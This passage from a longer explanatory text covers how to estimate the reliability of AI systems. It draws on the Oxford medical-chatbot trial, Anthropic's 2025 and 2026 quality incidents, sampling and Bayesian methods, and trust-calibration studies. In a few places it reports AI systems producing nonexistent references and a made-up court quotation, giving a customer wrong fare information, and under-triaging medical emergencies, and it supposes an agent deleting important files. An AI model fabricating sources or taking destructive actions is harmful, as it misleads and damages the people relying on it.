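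Failures may also be linked, which makes it wrong to simply multiply the individual rates. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite recent experiments in which agents based on the same model tended to fail together. Linked failures raise the success rate when every step has to succeed, because they fall on fewer jobs, but they let more errors through when one agent checks another. Suppose an agent makes an error in 10% of tasks, and a second agent checks its work. If the second agent misses 10% of those errors at random, 1% of tasks end with an undetected error. If it shares the misunderstanding behind every error, it catches none of them, and 10% of tasks end with an undetected error.

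### Models alone and people using them

A published average usually describes how a model performs when a test-writer gives it a complete question. Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues tested how much that matters in medicine. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes their randomised trial. Participants read scenarios written by doctors, including one about a young man with a severe headache after a night out and another about a new mother who was constantly out of breath. They had to identify possible conditions and decide what to do, such as see a family doctor or go to hospital.

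The trial had 1,298 participants in the UK, according to Nature Asia. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual sources, such as a search engine. Tested alone, the three models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and recommended a suitable next step 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose a suitable next step less than 44.2% of the time.

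People who used their usual sources did at least as well as those who used a chatbot. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people who used search tools identified the problem more than 40% of the time, which was statistically significantly more often than chatbot users did. The chatbots gave people no detectable advantage in deciding what to do next.

Bean and colleagues found three causes. Users often did not know which details to provide, small differences in wording led to very different answers, and the models mixed good advice with bad. In one example from Science News, two people described the symptoms of a type of stroke to GPT-4o. It correctly told the one who had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" to seek help immediately. It told the one who reported a "terrible headache" that it might be a migraine and that they should rest in a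 dark room. Only the first description conveyed that the pain was sudden, but a worried patient may not know that this matters.

A consultation has several steps. Suppose users give the model enough information 60% of the time, the model then identifies the condition 95% of the time, and users pick the right suggestion from its answer 60% of the time. The whole consultation would succeed 34% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model that scores 95% could produce a result like the one in the trial. Improving the model from 95% to 100% would raise the consultation's success rate by less than 2 percentage points.

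The participants were not ill, and real patients might describe their own symptoms better or worse than they would describe symptoms from a written scenario. The researchers examined only 30 conversations by hand, so the relative importance of the three causes is uncertain.

#### Later evidence

The three models were among the best available in late 2024 and are now about two years old. Later research covers parts of the same question. *SymptomAI* (2026) tested whether better questions from the AI could make up for what users leave out. It randomly assigned 13,917 people in the United States to one of five kinds of symptom assessment in the Fitbit app, some of which prompted the AI to ask follow-up questions, and compared the AI's lists of possible diagnoses with clinicians' lists. This measures the AI's conclusions, so it can't show whether users understood the advice or acted on it.

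A comparison closer to the Oxford trial enrolled 6,360 people in China and ended in July 2025. According to its registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* (2025), one group looked for health information with AI and another used an ordinary internet search.

Medical training may help people get more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with access to a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. The cases and models differed from those in the Oxford trial, so the results are only loosely comparable. Still, medical students are more likely than the general public to know which symptoms to mention and which suggestions make sense.

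Some problems with newer products come from the products themselves. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 test that gave written cases to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions. The service recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. If nine in ten questions were about cases manageable at home and the rest were about clear emergencies, the average error rate would be about 63%. An update that fixed every missed emergency might save lives, but it would lower that average by only about 5 points.

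### Requests affected and users affected

A company may report that a fault affected 5% of requests, but this does not determine how many users it affected. Suppose every user makes 20 requests. If each request fails independently 5% of the time, the share of users with at least one failure is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Now suppose every user has two sessions of ten requests, and each session independently has a 5% chance of a fault that makes all ten requests fail. The share of users affected is then 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, but each of them has at least ten failed requests.

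| | Independent failures | Failures that last a session |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that fail | 5% | 5% |
| Users affected | 64% | 10% |
| Average failures per affected user, out of 20 requests | 1.6 | 10.3 |

These two kinds of fault would also produce different public reports. If a system already failed 10% of requests, failing another 5% at random would raise a typical user's count from two failures in 20 requests to three, which few people would recognise as a change. When a fault lasts a whole session, most users see nothing unusual while a minority are certain that the system has broken, and both groups describe their experience accurately.

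### Anthropic's faults in August and September 2025

Something like this happened to Claude users in 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run its models. From August 5, one fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests between servers raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

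About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Once one message had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same exchange were likely to go there too, so some users got many degraded responses and others got none.

The 16% is a share of requests to one model in a single hour, while the 30% is a share of one product's users over several weeks. Neither is a failure rate, because a degraded response may still do what the user needed. On September 9, five days after the routing fix, Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), described the fault as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That description could be accurate for most of the period even though nearly a third of Claude Code's users received a degraded response.

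If requests had been misrouted independently at a constant rate of 0.8%, 30% of users would have had at least one misrouted request after about 45 requests each. A programming agent can reach that number quickly because it sends requests each time it reads a file or runs a test. The rate was also much higher than 0.8% for part of the period. So the fault probably affected fewer people than independent errors would have, but misrouted more of each person's requests, as we would expect if routing was persistent.

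The rate of misrouting also depended on the service people used to access Claude. On Amazon's Bedrock, it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, or about one in 550. On Google's Vertex AI, it affected fewer than one request in 250,000. Someone who used Sonnet 4 through Google could truthfully report no trouble while people using the same model elsewhere had problems.

Two more faults began in late August, on Google's TPU chips. One occasionally made the models choose very unlikely words, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers or code contained obvious syntax errors. The other, in the software that prepares programs for the chips, sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration, and the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Users could easily notice Thai characters in an English answer, but they had no simple way to tell when the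 most probable word had been removed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) explains that Anthropic runs its models on three types of hardware and intends users to get the same quality from each.

#### Why Anthropic's tests missed them

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began to investigate in late August, as the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Its evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The reports seemed to contradict one another because the three faults caused different symptoms on different services.

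The early fault was probably too small for most tests to detect. It misrouted 0.8% of requests, so even if every one of those requests had failed, the average score would have fallen by at most 0.8 percentage points. A test on correctly configured servers would have detected no decline. Anthropic has since committed to running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

### The Claude Code complaints of March and April 2026

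In 2026 users again complained that Claude Code had become worse. Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the company's products, while the models had stayed the same.

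| Change | Period | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Those using the default with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Those idle for over an hour, with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | April 16 to April 20 | Those with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 |

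Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort made the results slightly worse but much faster on most tasks. Many users preferred to wait for better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change. The tests had shown a loss of quality but not how much it would matter to these users.

The reasoning was deleted because of a change meant to save users money. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. A bug made it do this at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude lost the record of why it had made earlier changes, repeated itself and used tools oddly. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and trials by Anthropic's own staff did not catch the bug.

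Anthropic's staff struggled to reproduce the problem because it arose only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One of them changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and later committed to having more of its staff use the exact public version.

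The instruction to be brief limited the model's messages between actions to 25 words and most of its final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests and removed instructions one line at a time, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A drop in a system's success rate from 80% to 77% is easy to miss. If testers try 500 randomly chosen tasks before the change that caused it and another 500 after, they will detect the drop only about one time in five by the usual statistical standard. Detecting it four times in five would take about 2,900 tasks in each round. Reusing the same tasks in both rounds reduces that number, but only if they include the kind of work the change damaged.

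None of the three changes affected the API, the service that other companies' software uses to send requests directly to Claude. Researchers who tested the models through the API during those weeks would have found no decline from these changes. Their results could have been correct even though Claude Code users were right that it had become worse.

### When users notice a problem first

In both cases, users detected a real decline before the company's tests confirmed it. Users notice only some failures and choose their own tasks, but these biases do less harm when a user compares a system with its own past performance. Suppose a programmer notices half of all failures. If the true failure rate rises from 10% to 20%, the rate the programmer observes rises from 5% to 10%. Both observed rates are too low, but the programmer correctly concludes that failures have doubled.

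This works only if the task mix and the detection rate stay about the same. Either may change, especially once people hear that others are having trouble. If the failure rate stays at 10% but worried users check more carefully and notice 75% of failures instead of 50%, their noticed failure rate rises from 5% to 7.5%. Complaints can therefore increase without any further decline in the system, and users may remember the earlier version as better than it was.

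One person also needs a long record to detect a change. As with the two friends who compared notes, it takes about 430 requests before the change and another 430 after it to tell a noticed failure rate of 5% from one of 10%. Companies and heavy users can collect that many. Rentier Digital's *Claude Code Was Broken for 6 Weeks* (2026), a personal blog post, reports that an AI director at AMD published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions on April 2, when two of the three changes were in effect. Anthropic confirmed the faults three weeks later.

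Users also have the advantage of running the product as it really is. They leave sessions idle, return to them later and combine settings in ways that testers did not plan. A single example that others can repeat may therefore be more useful than thousands of ratings. Anthropic says it could find and fix the 2026 problems because people sent feedback through Claude Code or posted specific, reproducible examples. In its 2025 incident log, it likewise thanked users for detailed reports that helped isolate the faults.

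These two cases don't show how often such complaints are correct, because companies publish long explanations when they find a fault but have little reason to do so when they investigate a complaint and find nothing. The complaints also didn't establish the cause. Anthropic denied that it had ever lowered quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and traced what users had noticed to bugs in 2025 and product changes in 2026.

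Like the complaints on r/ChatGPT, the reports could reveal a problem but not its size. Nobody could have calculated from angry posts that 16% of requests had gone to the wrong servers, and Anthropic's averages had not shown that anything was wrong.

### Experience that goes out of date

When a system changes, its users' earlier experience may no longer apply. Pan, Hong and Xie make this a condition of any claim about reliability. They say evidence from one configuration may stop being valid when the developer changes the model, its instructions or its tools, so the affected parts need retesting.

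By the rule of three, if a user notices no failures in 300 independent uses, noticed failure rates of up to about 1% remain plausible. If an update that affects this user's tasks arrived after the first 250 uses, only the last 50 describe the current system, and rates of up to about 6% are plausible. A user who does not know about the update will keep relying on the 1% limit.

Between March 4 and April 20, 2026, Anthropic made three changes that reduced the quality of Claude Code and three that reversed them. The longest gap between consecutive changes was 22 days. A programmer who formed an opinion over the whole period was averaging results from several versions of the product, though the model's name had not changed.

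Published averages become outdated in the same way. One user quoted by InfoQ (2026) complained that it "feels deceptive" for a company to publish benchmark results obtained with one system prompt (the standing instructions it gives a model) and then change the prompt. The user asked Anthropic to at least announce such changes.

Announcing a change doesn't solve the whole problem, because people may not read the message or may not connect it with a bad result days later. Anthropic explained the lower reasoning effort in a message inside Claude Code, and later added notices and a control for changing it, but most users kept the new default.

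Repairs also make opinions outdated. A programmer who quit Claude Code in early April, after a week in which it kept forgetting its own work, had good reason to call it unreliable. Anthropic had removed all three causes by April 20, but someone who had already left would not find out, as in the hot-stove effect.

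## How to estimate reliability for one's own use

The office manager in the earlier example noticed fewer than half of the chatbot's failures. Checking a random sample of past requests would give a much better estimate of its failure rate, and most chatbots keep a history to sample from. The check has five steps.

1. Decide what counts as a failure before rereading any answers. Pan, Hong and Xie would include unacceptable actions, such as a breach of privacy, even when the result is correct. They count it as reliable behaviour when a system finds that it can't support a conclusion and refers the question to a person. The user still lacks an answer, so it helps to record "did not answer" separately from "answered wrongly".
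2. List the main kinds of task and count the requests of each kind.
3. Number the requests and let a random-number generator pick which ones to check.
4. Compare each answer with a source that does not depend on the AI.
5. Write down the product, model version, settings and date.

Users who rely on memory will mostly recall the failures they noticed, especially the dramatic ones. A random sample of past outputs is as likely to pick up a given failure they missed as one they noticed. They can also use the sample to estimate what share of failures they notice. If a user checks 100 outputs and finds ten failures, five of which they had noticed at the time, their detection rate is about 50%. With only ten failures, though, anything from 19% to 81% is plausible.

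A simple random sample of 50 requests would include only about ten of the manager's factual questions, which cause most of the failures. It is better to draw 25 emails and 25 factual questions and weight the results by the task mix. If one email in 25 fails (4%) and eight factual answers in 25 fail (32%), the manager's failure rate is about 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 32%, or 9.6%. Without the weighting, nine failures in 50 would give 18%.

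Users can sometimes check an AI's answer without reading the whole source document. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three ways for people to check AI-generated answers: using the full text, passages found by a search tool, or an AI's explanation of whether the text supported the answer. People worked faster with the passages than with the full text and were similarly accurate. The AI explanations were also quick to use, but people relied on them too much and made more mistakes.

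Keeping a written tally is important because correcting a system can change how accurate people think it is. Honeycutt and Nourani (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, found that people who gave a system feedback on questions that had a correct answer came to think it was less accurate, whether or not it had improved.

Each source of error has a partial remedy.

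| Source of error | What reduces it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | More checks, spread over different documents and projects | Rare failures |
| Unnoticed failures | An independent source | Errors in the source, and questions it does not cover |
| Vivid memories | Random selection | Requests missing from the history |
| Self-chosen tasks | Trying a few tasks the user has avoided | Tasks the user never thought of |
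| Other people's reports | Asking similar users how often they tried as well as how often it worked | Failures they missed |
| Updates | Dated records and fresh checks | Changes nobody announced |

### Combining the checks with a published average

Ten checks are too few to rely on alone. If six of the ten answers are successes, any success rate from 26% to 88% is plausible at 95% confidence. A published average can supply some of the missing information if the user treats it as a number of earlier observations:

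estimated success rate = (m × published success rate + s) / (m + n)

Here s is the number of successes in n random checks, and m is the number of observations the published figure counts as. Suppose the published success rate is 90% and the user counts it as 20 observations, or 18 successes and two failures. Adding six successes and four failures from the user's own checks gives 24 successes in 30, so the estimate is 80%. The plausible range narrows to 64–92%. Statisticians call this a Bayesian estimate, and the published figure supplies the *prior*, the belief held before seeing the new data.

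The weight m is not the number of questions in the test. A test with 10,000 questions can measure the success rate on those questions very precisely and still be a poor guide to someone else's work. The weight should depend on how far the user's own success rate is likely to be from the published one. If p is the published rate and g is the typical size of that gap (its standard deviation), then

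m = p × (1 − p) / g² − 1

The table applies this to a published success rate of 90%.

| Typical gap | Weight (m) | Estimate after 6 successes in 10 checks | Estimate after 60 successes in 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 99 | 87% | 75% |
| 6.5 points | 20 | 80% | 65% |
| 10 points | 8 | 73% | 62% |
| 15 points | 3 | 67% | 61% |
| Test is irrelevant | 0 | 60% | 60% |

A user might reasonably assume a gap of 3 percentage points between the published figure and their own results if the test used the same product for the same kind of work in the same language. A gap of 15 points is more realistic if the test poorly resembles the user's tasks. In Anthropic's data, Claude's success rates for software development and for managing personal life were 17 points apart. If the user can first adjust the published figure for their own mix of tasks, a large gap is less likely.

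Users should choose the weight before they start checking, or they may pick whichever one gives the answer they want. In the example, the checks suggest that the published figure is a poor match, because a system that succeeds on 90% of requests would have only about a 1% chance of failing four or more out of ten. The best response is to check more requests, because the choice of weight matters much less after 100 checks.

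### Separate estimates by task and subgroup

A good overall estimate can hide a task on which the system always fails. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a test with 90 items from one group of people and ten from another. If the system gets every item right for the first group and every item wrong for the second, its accuracy is 90%. A *disaggregated evaluation* exposes such failures by reporting results separately for each group, and the same method works for kinds of task.

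Each subgroup has less data than the whole, so its estimate is less precise. If 80% of checks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 77% to 82% with 1,000 checks, 71% to 87% with 100, and 44% to 97% with ten.

A user can combine a small subgroup's results with the overall success rate to estimate the subgroup's reliability. Suppose a firm checks 500 requests and finds that 90% succeeded, but only three of the five requests in Portuguese did, and only 30 of the 50 about spreadsheets. The success rate is 60% in both subgroups. If the firm gives the overall rate the weight of ten observations, the estimates become 80% for Portuguese and 65% for spreadsheets. Five requests are weak evidence of a problem, so the Portuguese estimate moves most of the way back to the overall rate. The spreadsheet estimate stays close to the observed 60% because it is based on 50 requests.

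*Multilevel models* do this for many subgroups at once and estimate from the data how much weight to give the overall rate. Barocas and colleagues note that such models suit small, overlapping groups but often depend on strong assumptions. Borrowing can also hide the problem that a disaggregated evaluation is meant to reveal. If the system's true failure rate on Portuguese requests is 40%, an estimate of 80% success is far too high. The firm should keep the raw counts beside the adjusted estimates and check more requests in Portuguese.

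Looking at many subgroups also produces false alarms. If a system works equally well for 20 separate subgroups, and each has a 5% chance of looking unusual by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory evaluations, which search for possible differences, from confirmatory ones, which test a difference researchers named in advance. They consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory.

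### What developers can publish

Developers can collect far more data than any user, so they can better measure success rates for small groups. They can publish results by language, task and type of user, with the number of cases and a range of uncertainty for each. They can also report results for combinations of these categories. The *Gender Shades* study of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph found higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for women overall or darker-skinned people overall. Existing photo collections contained few darker-skinned women (7.4% of one and 4.4% of another), so the researchers made their own from photographs of members of six national parliaments. Later research found that the companies had responded by reducing the gaps.

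Failure rates are often clearer than success rates. The American standards agency NIST, which tests face recognition, has warned that readers barely notice differences between numbers close to 100. An improvement from 98% to 99% halves the failures, though it looks trivial.

Disaggregated evaluation requires developers to know who belongs to which group, and Barocas and colleagues point out that people may not want companies to collect or guess that information. Even where developers have a standard place to publish limitations, many leave it empty. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, cite a finding that only 17.4% of the model cards (summaries of a model's properties) on the sharing site Hugging Face had a completed section on bias, risks and limitations. Published results also need updating when the system changes. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to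 build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends telling users about changes to a model so that they can adjust their expectations.

### Whether accuracy figures and training help

Better information doesn't always lead people to rely on AI more sensibly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people accept an AI's correct advice and reject its incorrect advice. Attempts to improve these decisions had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six.

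#### Stated and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how people combine a published accuracy figure with what they see for themselves. In their first experiment, 1,994 people made speed-dating predictions with a model's help. The researchers told some participants that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate and gave others no figure, but everyone saw the same predictions. After 20 cases, halfway through, all participants learned that the model had been right on 80% of them.

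The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before this feedback, and about 1.4% afterwards. The size of an effect is roughly proportional to the square root of these percentages, so the effect of the stated accuracy fell by about half. The formula predicts the same drop for people who treated the stated accuracy as worth 20 observations and then saw 20 more. The comparison is loose because the experiment measured switching rather than belief.

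In a second experiment, with 757 people, the researchers described the model as either 60% or 90% accurate, and it was then right in either 55% or 100% of the first 20 cases. The stated accuracy had no detectable effect on how often people followed the model after it had been right 55% of the time, but when it had always been right, people followed it more often if they had been told 90%. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, compared stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, and this larger difference still affected people after they had seen the model do badly.

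Merely showing people an accuracy figure can also increase their trust. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) found that people trusted a model for detecting deception more when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy.

People in Yin and colleagues' experiments received a reliable score for the model. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without one. In that study, 418 British adults saw 15 predictions about whether a skin lesion was cancerous, each with a score for how reliable the prediction was. They never learned which predictions were right, and their trust did not become better matched to the model's performance as they saw more cases. This agrees with Jones and colleagues' findings on people who aren't told the correct answers.

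Ventura and colleagues also varied what people learned beforehand and which set of 15 cases they saw. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust was from the model's performance, compared with 3% for the advance information. They conclude that experience matters more than instruction. But some of that difference is built into the measure, because even if everyone trusted the model equally, their trust would be closer to its performance on some sets than on others. The cases explained 6.4% of the variation in trust itself, and the information explained 5.4%.

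#### Confidence displays

A confidence score for each answer might help a user decide which answers to check, which an overall accuracy figure can't do. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw the model's predicted probabilities recovered from its errors 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for people who saw AI-written explanations, though the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Having the AI's answer raised accuracy from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%, but the study found no evidence that adding probabilities or explanations raised it further.

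Confidence scores can also depend on how someone asks for them. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) warns that a threshold set with one prompt may not work with another. A user who decides to check every answer below 80% confidence should therefore test that rule on their own random sample, and again after changing the prompt.

#### Warnings and lessons

General warnings seem to reduce trust without teaching people when to trust. Zhou, Tu and colleagues gave 500 American adults either the usual notice that AI can make mistakes or a series of cards explaining specific risks. The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. People's confidence in deciding when to use it did not improve (3.97 with the notice, 3.85 with the cards). The experiment did not test whether their decisions were right, so it can't show whether the lower trust was an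 improvement.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), 36 Estonian students solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Students who had read a short text about ChatGPT's limitations accepted 49% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. But they also rejected 37% of the correct suggestions, compared with 19% for the others. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes an image classification experiment in which urging people to be sceptical likewise tended to make their performance worse.

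Specific lessons have had more promising results. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 Turbo for each of 20 exam questions, taught them about its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen became better at predicting its failures. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions that did not fit the questions.

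The study had no control group, reused the same questions, and recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends. An earlier study using the same lessons found that people working with the AI did not answer more questions correctly. Both results can be true, because someone who knows the AI will fail may still not know the answer.

Practice at questioning AI may help as well. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 French pupils who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. Two days later, both groups solved science problems using suggested prompts, some of which left out important details. When pupils used an incomplete prompt, those from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They also judged the AI's answers more accurately. The researchers assigned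 whole classes rather than individuals, and excluded 27 workshop pupils who missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

### Personal tests and public benchmarks

Many people choose an AI system by trying it on a few favourite prompts. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) studies this practice, known as "vibe-testing". Users try tasks from their own work, compare two models' answers side by side, repeat a prompt to see whether the answer changes, and keep a list of prompts for each new release.

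Supporters of personal tests argue that benchmarks (public tests with fixed questions) don't closely resemble real work and don't measure some qualities users care about, such as tone. Benchmarks can also suffer from *contamination*, meaning that a model's training data includes the test questions or close copies of them. Suppose a model has seen 20% of the questions and gets all of those right, but only 70% of the rest. It will score 76%, although it would get only 70% of new questions right. Test questions that stay private avoid this problem.

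Personal tests can mislead because they are small and the judge usually knows which model wrote each answer. If two models are equally good, ten side-by-side comparisons will produce a split of 7–3 or more lopsided about a third of the time. With 30 comparisons, a split of 21–9 or more lopsided happens only about 4% of the time. Brand loyalty adds a bias that more comparisons won't remove. A user can reduce it by asking someone else to remove the names and shuffle the answers, though an answer's style may still reveal which model wrote it.

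People often save the prompts that a model failed and try them on its successor, which can also make the successor look better than it is. Suppose the old model has an 80% chance of succeeding each time on every prompt. Its score on the saved prompts is 0%, because only its failures were saved. An equally good successor will get about 80% of them right and look like a huge improvement. Running the old model again on the same day as the new one would expose the error.

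Benchmarks are the better way to narrow a long list of models to two or three, because they include far more questions than one person could grade. Finding out how often the chosen model fails at a particular person's work still requires a random sample of that work. A blind comparison on randomly chosen past requests keeps the main advantage of a personal test and removes most of its faults.

### When checking costs more than it is worth

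Checking an answer is worthwhile if

failure rate × share of failures the check catches × cost of a failure > cost of the check

Suppose 5% of reworded emails fail and each failure wastes ten minutes. Even a perfect check would save only half a minute per email on average, so a two-minute check would take more time than it saves. Now suppose 30% of factual answers fail and each wrong answer wastes two hours. A ten-minute check that catches 80% of the errors would save about 29 minutes per answer on average, before subtracting the time spent checking.

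A random sample also takes time. Fifty checks at five minutes each take more than four hours. The sample is useful only if the result could change what the user does, and someone who uses a chatbot for party invitations would probably keep using it whether it succeeded 80% or 95% of the time.

As described earlier, asking the AI is worthwhile if the chance of success exceeds c / (1 + c), where a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good. Suppose ten checks and a published average give a plausible range of 64% to 92% for that chance. If c is 1, the threshold is 50%, below the whole range, so asking is worthwhile and the user can stop checking. If c is 4, the threshold is 80%, near the middle of the range, and more checks could show whether asking is worthwhile.

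### Rare and severe failures

One person's use is too small a sample to measure the rate of very rare failures. If an agent deletes important files once in 50,000 requests, a person who makes 20 requests a day will see this about once in seven years. By the rule of three, a clean record in the meantime proves little. But 10,000 such users would together see about four cases a day, and in less than a month they would see the roughly 96 failures needed to estimate the rate to within 20%.

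Estimating a failure rate requires both a record of incidents and a count of requests. Pan, Hong and Xie mention a Deloitte Australia report that contained nonexistent references and a made-up court quotation, and an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Such cases show how systems fail, but not how often, because they don't include a count of uses. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend that incident registries also publish a measure of use, such as hours of work or the number of times an agent used a tool.

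Selective reporting can still distort pooled data. If one company reports half of its serious incidents and another reports a tenth, the first company's product will look five times as dangerous even if the two are equally safe. Until better records exist, users can do more to limit the harm from rare failures than to measure how often they happen. They can keep backups, give an agent only the permissions it needs, and require a person's approval before it deletes files or sends money.
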